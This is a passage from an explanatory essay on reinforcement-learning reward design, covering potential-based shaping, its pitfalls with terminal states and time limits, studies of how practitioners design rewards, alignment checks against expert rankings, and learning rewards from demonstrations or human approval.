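On a ten-by-ten grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Halving this potential gives a poor estimate of the true values, but both versions sped up learning.

In a second experiment, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. The designers guessed that the five stages would take equally long and that the agent was on average halfway through its current stage. If t is the estimated length of the whole trip and n the number of flags collected so far, that gives

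Φ₀ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

Each flag then raises the potential by a fifth of the trip's length. A designer would be tempted to add a bonus for picking up flags anyway, and this version cannot make collecting them more attractive than finishing. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate. The designers could estimate the values in these small worlds with simple arithmetic, and the grids had no walls to make the distances misleading.

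### The same effect without any extra reward

Potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial Q-values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward, while the other receives only the original reward but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values.

Suppose both agents move from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 3, receive no reward from the task, and use γ = 0.9. The shaped agent has Q-values of zero and gets an extra reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so its estimate was 0.7 too low. The other agent has Q-values of 2 and 3, so its estimate of 2 was also 0.7 below its target of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Both agents raise their estimates by the same fraction of 0.7.

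The proof extends this to all of training by induction. At the start, neither agent has changed any Q-value. If their changes have been identical so far, their Q-values differ only by the potentials, so, by the calculation above, the next experience changes both agents' Q-values by the same amount. The changes therefore stay identical as long as the agents have the same experiences.

The two agents will also tend to have the same experiences. In any state, the second agent's Q-values are all higher by the same Φ(s), so the differences between actions' Q-values are the same for both agents. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on those differences, and under such rules both agents choose each action with the same probability. Examples include always taking the best action, usually taking the best action but sometimes a random one, and the common softmax rule, which favours better actions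 without excluding the others.

This explains why the method is safe and why it is limited. Q-learning reaches the same Q-values from any starting values, provided it tries every action in every state often enough and its learning rate falls suitably. Shaping with a potential changes where learning begins, and so how long it takes, but not what the agent learns in the limit. Wiewiora recommends that designers with a table of Q-values fill it in with the potential and leave the reward alone. A neural network has no table to fill in, so the extra reward may still be the easier way to supply the information.

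Wiewiora also warns that if the starting values are below the true values, the time an agent needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. Starting values that are too high avoid this in environments without randomness. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (August 2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by directing exploration to the wrong places.

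### The best potential is the answer

Ng and colleagues point out that the optimal value function, V\*, is the potential that would make learning easiest. In the maze of 25 squares, this potential is 0.31 at the start and rises to 1 on the square before the exit. Every correct move then earns exactly 0, and every other move earns a negative reward. For example, bumping into the wall at the start earns −0.015. The agent no longer has to wait 24 moves to find out whether its first move was right.

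But a designer who knows V\* has already solved the task. Anyone who also knows where each move leads can look one move ahead and pick the state with the highest value, without any learning. The learner needs shaping because it lacks this function, and the designer usually lacks it too. The designer can offer an estimate, such as the distance to the goal, but making a good one requires knowing the task. The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change which policy is optimal, but the designer still has to know roughly how good each state is.

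Even V\* helps only a learner that can use it. Shaping gives the agent the information sooner, but in the maze the correct first move beats bumping into the wall by 0.015, the same margin as without shaping.

Starting values can hide this difference. In the grid experiment by Müller and Kudenko, using V\* as a potential failed when Q-values started at 1 or −1. If all Q-values start at Q₀, the first update for an action raises its Q-value only when the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. In the maze, with γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, this threshold is 0.05. A correct move earns 0, so its Q-value falls and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05. Bumping into the wall earns −0.015, which is above the threshold, so the Q-value of the agent's first mistake rises and the agent repeats it.

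Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, chosen to cancel the mismatch. They tested this on a grid with a nearly perfect potential, three starting values and two reward functions. When only the goal earned a reward, agents reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps if the constant matched the starting values, but not otherwise. Choosing the constant requires knowing the algorithm's starting values, which are hard to determine in a neural network because training on some states also changes the estimates for others.

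In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO to play a broker who trades with clients, some of whom know more than the broker does. Other researchers had solved this game mathematically, so Wong and Campajola could use the exact optimal value, V\*, as the potential. The average payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, so there was no reliable gain.

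The policy's neural network could learn the right actions when Wong and Campajola supplied them as examples, so it was not the obstacle. Their tests instead showed that PPO's value estimates did not reliably rank nearby actions. Shaping doesn't change the differences in value between actions, so it may not have addressed this problem. A result from one trading game doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a perfect potential is not always enough.

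### How a run ends

The cancellation works only if the last state of a run has zero potential. Suppose a building has two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 2, and a designer gives them potentials of 5 and 3. With no discounting and a potential of zero at the start, the total return is 6 for the first exit and 5 for the second, so the agent prefers the worse one. Setting both potentials to zero restores the right order. Marek Grześ set out this requirement in 2017. It is easy to overlook because it seems natural to give the goal the highest potential.

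Time limits are harder to handle because a run can stop in any state. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero in the state where time runs out. This keeps the total extra reward the same for every run, but it can produce a large reward at an arbitrary moment. In their grid with a reward of −1 per step, the constant that matched starting values of zero lowered the potentials to about −20. When time ran out, the potential rose to 0, and the agent received about 20 points wherever it was. Some agents learned quickly, while others kept returning to a square where an earlier run had timed out.

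The alternative is to leave the potential as it is when time runs out. The error is then at most γᵀ times the largest potential. With γ = 0.99, that is 4% of the largest potential after 324 steps but 37% after 100, so the guarantee is much weaker for short runs. An algorithm that counts the estimated value of the last state, as Knox advises, can avoid this error, because that estimate should be lower in the shaped task by exactly the potential the agent has kept. The designer needs to know how the training code handles the time limit before choosing a potential for the last step.

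### Small steps and standing still

Potential-based rewards can also have the wrong sign for a single step. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent is in a state with a potential of 100. If it moves to a state with a potential of 101, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, a small penalty for progress. In general, Müller and Kudenko show that progress earns a penalty when it is smaller than

Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ

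which is about 1.01 in this example. With negative potentials, the error goes the other way. An agent that stands still at −100 earns 1 point a step, and an agent that slips back by less than 1.01 also gets a positive reward.

These amounts cancel over the whole run, so the theorem still holds, but a learner at the start of training responds mostly to immediate rewards. The problem also gets worse when decisions become more frequent and the engineer leaves the discount per step unchanged, because each step then makes less progress but is discounted just as much.

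One solution is to make the potential grow exponentially, so that whether a step earns a reward or a penalty depends on the size of the step, not on where the agent is. Müller and Kudenko rescaled their potentials to run from 0 to 1, then raised 32 to the rescaled value. At γ = 0.99, any step that moves up by more than about 0.3% of the range earns a positive reward.

### Lava and a limited view

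*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, November 2026) measured several of these effects separately. In the experiment, PPO was trained to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap in it. Stepping into the lava ended the run with no reward. The agent saw only a seven-by-seven patch of squares and had no memory. Without shaping, it soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the gap, and 88% of the runs that timed out ended on the near side of the lava.

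They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the walking distance around obstacles. They also tried a bonus that rewarded any reduction in straight-line distance but did not penalize moving away. Each condition had ten training runs of three million steps.

| Extra reward | Average success rate over training | Training runs that never learned | Early attempts ending in lava |
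|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1 of 10 | 23% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 45% | 3 of 10 | 53% |
| Potential from walking distance | 84% | 0 of 10 | 29% |
| Simple bonus for getting closer | 0% | 10 of 10 | 8% |

The simple bonus failed completely, and just as badly on an easier grid with a wall in place of the lava. The agents went in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that moving back and forth between two squares could earn a discounted total of about 2.0, comparable to what the agent gets for reaching the goal. The straight-line potential used the same distances and violated no guarantee, but it did not do detectably better than no shaping. Only the walking distance helped, because it led the agent through the gap, but the designer needs a map of the obstacles to calculate it.

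The deaths in lava follow from the rule about final states. Both potentials were −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal. Lava ends the run, so its potential must also be 0. Halfway across, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12 under the straight-line potential. The total shaping reward over a whole run is the same for dying as for succeeding, so the optimal policy still avoids lava, but an untrained agent hasn't learned that yet. This would be a serious drawback for a real robot that learns by trial, since the theorem doesn't rule out accidents during training.

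In another test, Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced the agents' view to five by five squares. On the grid with a wall, every agent without shaping learned, but three of the ten with the walking-distance potential never did. These three walked in loops until time ran out, which earned them more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal (2.5 to 2.8 points against 2.1) because negative potentials reward an agent for staying far away. That incentive may not fully explain the failures. Two of ten agents still failed after the researchers raised the potentials to penalize standing still, and the cause remains unknown.

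### Robots, safety rules and pictures

Engineers who train robots have found a different advantage in potentials. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run at a commanded speed. They added rewards for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.6 metres and moving the legs symmetrically. One version gave the robot these rewards directly at every step, and the other used them as potentials.

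Earlier studies on small problems had reported much faster learning with potentials, but here the gain was marginal. When the researchers multiplied the weight of each reward by factors from 0.1 to 10, performance changed much less with potentials than with direct rewards. With large weights on direct rewards, the robot satisfied the hints but performed worse on the task. For example, it stayed rigidly upright, although runners naturally lean and sway. Designers usually don't know the right weight, and with potentials they can be further off without spoiling the result.

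The robot trained with potentials also ran at an average height of 0.64 metres, which differed from the designers' guess of 0.6, while the robot with direct rewards ran at 0.596. The theorem suggests that a hint should allow this kind of difference. But without shaping, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inward, and the potentials corrected this. The potentials could not have made such a difference if training had always reached the optimal policy. They probably helped because the unshaped robots had settled into a worse gait that kept them from falling early in training.

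Jeon and colleagues gave up the exact guarantee to get these results. Training was unstable with γ = 0.99 in the shaping reward, so they set γ to 1 there and kept 0.99 in the algorithm. Their robot made 100 decisions a second, and at that rate most real progress is too small to earn a positive reward under the exact formula. The change adds 0.01Φ(s′) to the exact shaping reward, which amounts to giving the robot the direct reward at 1% of its strength. This is a small departure from the exact formula, and it was worthwhile in their experiments.

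In *RECREG* (October 2026), Goodall and Belardinelli report a less encouraging result. They trained an agent under a safety rule that depended on the order of events, and a simple machine with 22 states tracked how close the agent was to breaking the rule. They used two potentials based on this machine to train a backup policy that takes over when the agent is about to do something unsafe. The first, an automatic calculation of how near each state was to a violation, made training somewhat unstable and led to a worse policy. The second, based on the shortest way back to the machine's initial state, made training more stable and led to the best policy. With a different learning algorithm, shaping destabilised training altogether. The test used a single grid world and shaped a safety cost instead of the task reward, but it shows that two reasonable potentials can have opposite effects on the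 same learner.

If a bad potential can only slow learning down, designers may be able to use advice that is easy to obtain but unreliable. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) obtained potentials from small vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. The model receives a description of the goal and two pictures of a robot arm, and picks the picture closer to the goal. A neural network learns a score from many such choices, and this score is used as the potential. Müller and Kudenko capped the potential at 0.9 to keep it below the reward of 1 for success.

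The choices were often wrong. The share of correct choices ranged from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, such as opening a drawer or a microwave. Always picking the same side would have been correct 49.5% of the time. One model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time. Even so, agents with these potentials learned faster than agents with only the success reward. On a button-pressing task, where 59% of the choices were correct, they also did better than agents with a hand-written reward. When the researchers added a score learned this way directly to the reward, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

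They then replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy. Agents learned clearly faster once at least 60% of the labels were correct. When most were wrong, the agents did worse at first than those without shaping. But even agents given only wrong labels learned the task and eventually did better than the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that a misleading potential may have made the agents explore more. These results support the theorem's practical value, at least in tasks where the agent can easily recover from early mistakes.

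### Potentials that change during training

The vision-language potentials changed as the model labelled new pictures, whereas the original theorem covers fixed ones. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended it in 2012 by adding the time to the formula:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent enters s, and t′ is the time when it enters s′. The gains still cancel if the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering. Suppose a state's potential is 2 when the agent enters, and an update raises it to 5 before the agent leaves. The formula must still subtract 2. If the program subtracts 5 instead, the agent loses 3 points that it never received.

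The equivalence with starting Q-values no longer holds, because no single set of starting values can reproduce advice that arrives later. Many modern algorithms also store old experiences and learn from them repeatedly. Müller and Kudenko recalculate the shaping rewards of all stored experiences after each update to match the latest potential. But the Q-values learned under the old potential remain out of date until further learning corrects them. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists how the speed of such changes relates to the learner's stability as one of the field's unresolved problems.

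### Turning any advice into a potential

People often give advice about actions rather than states, such as "turn left here" or "that was a good move". A potential can depend on the action as well, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). This shaping reward subtracts Φ(s, a) from the Q-values, which can change which action looks best, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it chooses an action. The designer still has to find a potential that expresses the advice.

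A method from 2015, dynamic potential-based advice, promised to do this automatically for any advice at all. Let A be the reward that the adviser would like to give at each step. The program learns a second set of values alongside the Q-values, using −A as the reward, and takes these values as the potential. Once they have settled, they satisfy on average

Φ(s, a) = −A + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A. The shaping reward therefore equals the advice but has the form of a difference in potentials. The potentials all start at zero, so it seemed that the agent had nothing to add back and that its optimal policy would stay the same.

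The corridor is a counterexample to this claim. Let A be 3 for each forward step before the last and 0 for each step back. Once the potentials settle, the agent receives the same simple bonus that made pacing the best policy at γ = 0.999. In 2020, Paniz Behboudian and colleagues, including one of the method's inventors, found the error in the proof. The shaped Q-values differ from the original ones by the current potential, not the initial one. Once the potential reflects the advice, it is no longer zero, so an agent that doesn't add it back to the Q-values follows the advice even where it conflicts with the task. Adding it back restores the original ranking of actions, but it also removes the advice's influence on the agent's choices.

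Their alternative keeps the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the task and the value of the advice separately, and combines them only when choosing an action. The weight on the advice falls to zero during training, so the agent's final choices depend only on the task. The designer has to decide how quickly to reduce this weight, and the right rate depends on how fast the agent learns.

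## How often do experienced designers get rewards wrong?

Since 1999, when Ng and colleagues published the theory of potential-based shaping, designers have had a way to add hints to a reward function without changing which behavior is optimal. In practice, most write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

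This does not mean their rewards were bad. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of the task, or when the designer is tuning hints that are separate from the true reward. Otherwise, they argue, the designer is changing the problem to suit the program that is supposed to solve it.

A trained agent's behaviour is also unreliable evidence of whether its reward function is right. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward looks bad when the algorithm fails to maximise it, and a bad one looks good when it happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment. In their example, two reward functions on a grid of nine squares have identical optimal policies if every move goes as intended, but very different ones if some moves don't. A designer who tested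 only on the predictable grid could not tell which reward was wrong.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten of them in detail. They asked the authors for information missing from those ten papers, then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four checks in the table indicates a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

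| What the check looks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Hints mixed into the reward | 13 of 19 papers clearly, 2 more arguably |
| Outcomes ranked in an order people would reject | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 that allowed the calculation |
| Loopholes that agents learned to use | No blatant ones |
| Outcomes left out | Discussed through examples |
| Outcomes counted twice | Discussed through examples |
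| Design by trial and error | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The hints included rewards for overtaking, for keeping away from other vehicles and for steering straight at all times. The reward for steering straight penalises the car at every bend, although steering straight is good advice for a beginner on a straight road.

Knox and colleagues studied ten papers in detail, including eight of the 13 with clear hints. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether they might change the optimal policy, and only two acknowledged using shaping at all. Only three reported the returns their agents earned. Without the return, a reader who learns that a car often crashes can't tell whether the reward encouraged crashing or the algorithm failed to learn.

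Classifying a term as a hint takes some judgment. Knox and colleagues count a penalty for straying into the oncoming lane as shaping, although their own list of things a driving reward should measure includes obeying the law. The result about crashes is more solid because it depends only on arithmetic and a preference that nearly everyone shares. The checks apply only to the reward functions, so a car with a faulty reward may still drive acceptably if training stops early enough.

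Incomplete descriptions make such faults hard for others to find. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, any of which can change the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for the details missing from the other nine.

More recent surveys also contain such hints. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (2025) describes one car whose reward penalises getting too close to other vehicles, and another whose designers used shaping to guide it through traffic.

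### Thirty designers and one small task

Published papers show the final reward function but not how the designer arrived at it. To observe the process, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the Hungry Thirsty grid. Each participant chose the four reward numbers, a learning algorithm and settings such as the discount factor. They had to train at least three agents and talk through their reasoning as they worked. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent's cumulative score was among the ten best.

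The reward had to work wherever the food and water were, and their positions changed each time a participant trained a new agent. All the available algorithms could learn with the task metric as the reward, but 97% of participants added hints.

Booth and colleagues then tested the submitted rewards without relying on the participants' learning algorithms. They computed a nearly optimal policy for each reward and discount factor, and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy under the task metric. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. In total, 16 participants, or 53%, submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout.

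This was after the researchers had made the task easier. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid. In the hardest layout, 4 of the 12 participants passed on the large grid and 10 of the 18 passed on the small one.

### Good states and good runs

Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good it was to be in each state. One ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best (a reward of 1), followed by being only hungry (0.3), only thirsty (−0.35) and both (−1). Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy under this reward is to drink forever.

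The participant had ranked the states but not considered how the rewards would add up. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 on the occasional step when it is thirsty, an average of about 0.18 per step. It has to leave the water to eat. If the food is nine steps away, as in the hardest layout on the small grid, the agent has only a 39% chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty. Whenever it becomes thirsty, it has to walk back to the water, earning −1 on each step.

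The table shows the average undiscounted reward per step for an agent that only drinks and for one that goes to eat whenever it can. The second participant assigned rewards of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither.

| Reward function | Drinking forever | Eating, food 3 steps away | Eating, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
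| First participant | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Second participant | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

By this calculation, both participants' rewards favour eating when the food is close and drinking when it is far away. A designer whose test agents happened to get easy layouts might see nothing wrong.

While working, the second participant warned that an agent might "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but still chose a reward with that flaw. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up. Those who understood the principle would still have needed to work out the totals for each layout, which is tedious even with four numbers.

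The states that participants called good were often ones that lead to reward later. Being at the water is good because it allows the agent to eat afterwards. In reinforcement learning terms, such a state has a high value, but that is no reason to give it a high reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage a slight confusion of reward and value can do.

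Their example has three states. The agent waits in a common state that gives no reward, passes through an intermediate state that gives a reward of −1, and reaches a goal that gives a large reward, then has to wait again. Suppose the goal gives 20 and the wait lasts 50 steps on average. Each cycle takes an average of 52 steps and earns 19, or 0.37 per step. A designer who regards the intermediate state as promising might give it +1 instead of −1. The cycle then earns 0.40 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and, by the true reward, loses a point on every step, which is the worst possible result.

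Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They expect a similar problem wherever an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay at a stepping stone indefinitely. The Hungry Thirsty grid is a milder case, since the agent can always stay at the water while the food may be nine steps away.

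Judgments about which states are good are useful in a potential function. If the first participant had used the four numbers as potentials and added the resulting shaping reward to the task metric, the optimal policy would have stayed the same, though the time limit might have complicated this.

### How much the figures can support

The participants had all studied or used reinforcement learning, but few were far into their careers. Seventeen were PhD students, five were master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Passing a course that covered the subject in depth was enough to qualify. With only 30 participants, the true failure rate among people with similar experience could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

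The study's conditions could have raised or lowered the failure rate. Participants had an hour, much less time than an engineer would spend on a real project, and their bonus depended on a cumulative score, which encouraged them to add hints that sped up learning. The test was also strict, because a reward failed if its policy fell short in any layout, even if the participant's discount factor was at fault. On the other hand, real tasks usually need more than four numbers, and their designers rarely have an exact task metric to copy into the reward.

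The study's figure for overfitting is less reliable. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward function and whose final choice was valid in at least the easiest layouts. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C with every function these participants had tried. They counted a participant's final choice as overfit if, under any of the three algorithms, one of that participant's other functions led to at least 20,000 more steps without hunger, out of a million. By this definition, 15 of the 22 had overfitted.

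This is a low bar. Participants tried about four functions on average, so a typical final choice had to pass about nine comparisons. The researchers also replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings with standard ones. The threshold leaves room for chance to decide some comparisons, too. In the most extreme result from the researchers' computer experiments, one average fell by far more than 20,000 steps when they repeated the test with more agents, though most averages probably vary less than that.

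Some differences in performance between reward functions are too large to be luck. One participant tried rewards of −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.1 for being only hungry, −0.1 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Agents trained on these rewards with DDQN averaged 138,092 steps without hunger. The participant finally chose −5, 15, 5 and 100 for the same four states, and the average fell to 1,031. The final rewards are close to the earlier ones multiplied by 100, so their size may have caused much of the drop. Another participant said during the study, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important", which Booth and colleagues classify as design by folklore.

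### Checking a reward against an expert's ranking

The participants could test a reward only by training an agent with it. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a check that requires no training, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. This is the score that came to 0.67 for the driving reward of 10, 0 and −50. The formula uses an expert's choices between pairs of runs, also called trajectories:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

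P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs with equal returns where the expert prefers one, and Y is the number of pairs with different returns that the expert considers equally good.

We can score four 200-step runs in the Hungry Thirsty grid with the first participant's reward. The expert cares only about how long the agent is fed.

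| Run | Steps fed and not thirsty | Steps only hungry | Steps hungry and thirsty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats often | 60 | 60 | 80 | −2 |
| Eats a little | 20 | 80 | 100 | −56 |
| Only drinks | 0 | 180 | 20 | 34 |
| Wanders | 0 | 20 | 180 | −174 |

The expert considers the last two runs equally bad, so Y is 1. The returns match the expert's ranking on three pairs. They contradict it on two, because the run in which the agent only drinks has a higher return than both runs in which it eats. The coefficient is 1/√(5 × 6), or 0.18, which correctly suggests that something is wrong.

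If the designer leaves out the run in which the agent only drinks, the three remaining pairs all agree and the coefficient rises to its maximum of 1, even though the same reward function can still lead the agent to drink forever. The coefficient can reveal a fault only if the set of runs includes behaviour that exposes it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend choosing runs that differ clearly, for example by partly training agents with different rewards. In this grid, scores from 12 such runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

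A high coefficient also doesn't mean that an algorithm can learn from the reward. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same when a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, if the compared runs have the same starting conditions. This is useful for judging which behavior a reward function favors, but it means that multiplying the rewards by 100, which may have ruined DDQN's results in the earlier study, would leave the coefficient unchanged. The method also assumes that the expert's ranking is correct, but it doesn't need a known true reward for comparison, as the distance measure that Gleave and colleagues developed does.

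Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners who had all done research in reinforcement learning. The participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty grid. Without the coefficient, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three made no mistakes, but six did no better than chance. With the coefficient, the participants picked the better function 93% of the time.

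The task made the coefficient look especially useful because the researchers used the same task metric to rank the runs and to decide which reward function was better. A real expert's ranking would be less exact. The researchers also deliberately included rewards whose designers had scored each state by how good it seemed, so the 65% does not measure how well practitioners judge ordinary rewards. Choosing between two reward functions is also easier than writing one.

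### More recent evidence

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to each choose eight weights for a reward that would train a simulated spacecraft to land between two flags. All 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work or research. They saw 15 pairs of video clips, along with the clip an expert preferred in each pair and the returns that their current weights gave to both clips. Six participants also saw the coefficient. Nobody could train an agent while choosing the weights.

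The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final weights. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. The 20% average comes from five people and has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so one person's agents must have landed nearly every time and the other four people's agents almost never. Results also varied widely in the group that saw the coefficient.

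Four in five is a high failure rate for people with this much training, but five people are too few to estimate a general rate. The participants also couldn't train an agent and correct what went wrong, as they normally would, and some agents may have failed because of the algorithm. Participants adjusted their weights only slightly less often with the coefficient (44 times on average, compared with 50 without it), but they reported a workload about 30% lower.

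These newer studies are no larger than the earlier ones. Shi and Knox still relied on the driving audit and the study of 30 participants when they wrote in August 2026 that even experienced practitioners make such errors.

Reward functions that specialists publish for others to use can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots with built-in rewards that researchers use to measure how well other methods work. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two raters judged the movement in all nine unnatural. The robots flailed wildly when they were supposed to walk or crawl.

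The raters were two of the paper's authors, and a strange gait is not necessarily a failure. To check whether the rewards were at fault, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the rewards for walking and crawling do not require the robot to walk or crawl in a humanlike way.

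Specialists can also get a complicated reward right if they have enough time. The racing agent that once followed its opponents instead of overtaking them came from the project that produced GT Sophy, which went on to beat top human players of Gran Turismo. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined GT Sophy's reward function over a long period, and that the resulting agent obeys the standard rules of motorsport. Fully testing a revised reward means training a new agent, which takes about ten days on a high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

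## Does learning the reward from people remove the difficulty?

Most projects can't spend as long refining a reward function as GT Sophy's designers did, so researchers have looked for ways to get the reward from people without having them write a formula. A person can show the agent how to do the task, approve or disapprove of what it does, or pick the better of two attempts, and a program then calculates the rewards. Engineers still have to decide which judgments to collect, how to turn them into rewards and how long to train on the result, and those decisions depend on how the learning algorithm behaves.

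### Inferring the reward from a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of someone who does the task well and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for doing so.

In the simplest case, the program is given the demonstrator's whole policy and how each action changes the state. It writes the value of every state in terms of the unknown rewards, then requires that the demonstrator's action in each state lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. If rewards depend only on the state, the current reward is the same for every action and cancels out of this comparison, as Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show.

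Suppose a robot can be in the hall or the kitchen, and the demonstrator always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Each step in the hall gives a reward h and each step in the kitchen a reward k. The kitchen then has a value of k/(1 − γ) and the hall a value of h + γk/(1 − γ). The demonstrated policy is optimal if the kitchen's value is at least as high as the hall's, which simplifies to

k ≥ h

Infinitely many reward functions meet this condition. One of them gives zero in both rooms, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and they suggest choosing the reward function that separates the demonstrated policy most clearly from the others. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives −1 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen. The conditions are linear in the rewards, so linear programming, a standard method, can find the answer quickly. But the rule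 is only a convention, since the demonstrator may prefer the kitchen only slightly.

The other two algorithms handle very large state spaces and demonstrators whose policy the program knows only from a few recorded runs. In these cases, the program treats the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same assumption for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade one aim against another. The program learns the weights from the demonstrations, but the designer still has to list the features. If no feature indicates that a school is nearby, the program can't learn that the driver slows down because of it.

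Demonstrations also reveal little about outcomes that competent people avoid. In the indifference test for driving, a safe trip returned 10 and staying parked returned 0. If a driver sets out when the risk of a crash is one in 100,000, an observer can conclude only that a crash returns at least −999,990, which allows even the unrealistic value of −50. To rule that value out, the observer would have to see the driver stay at home because of the risk. If this happened on an icy day with a risk of one in 1,000, the return for a crash could still be anywhere from −999,990 to −9,990, a hundredfold range.

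The engineer also has to make an assumption about how well the demonstrator plans, like the one the number β represents in inverse reward design. A method that treats every action as optimal will interpret a driver's missed turn as a preference for the longer road.

### Approval from a watching trainer

Some tasks are too hard for most people to demonstrate. A robot may have more joints than anyone can control at once, and only a trained pilot can fly a helicopter. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) point out that people can often judge such behaviour even when they can't produce it. Their method, TAMER, lets a trainer watch the agent and press one key to approve and another to disapprove.

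At each time step, the program adds up the trainer's feedback since the previous step and uses it to adjust a model that predicts how much approval each action will get in each state. If the trainer pressed nothing, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

People give feedback late, so the program has to work out which action the feedback refers to. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. They assumed that trainers respond 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after an action, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a trainer presses a feedback key just as a step ends, that step gets no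 credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

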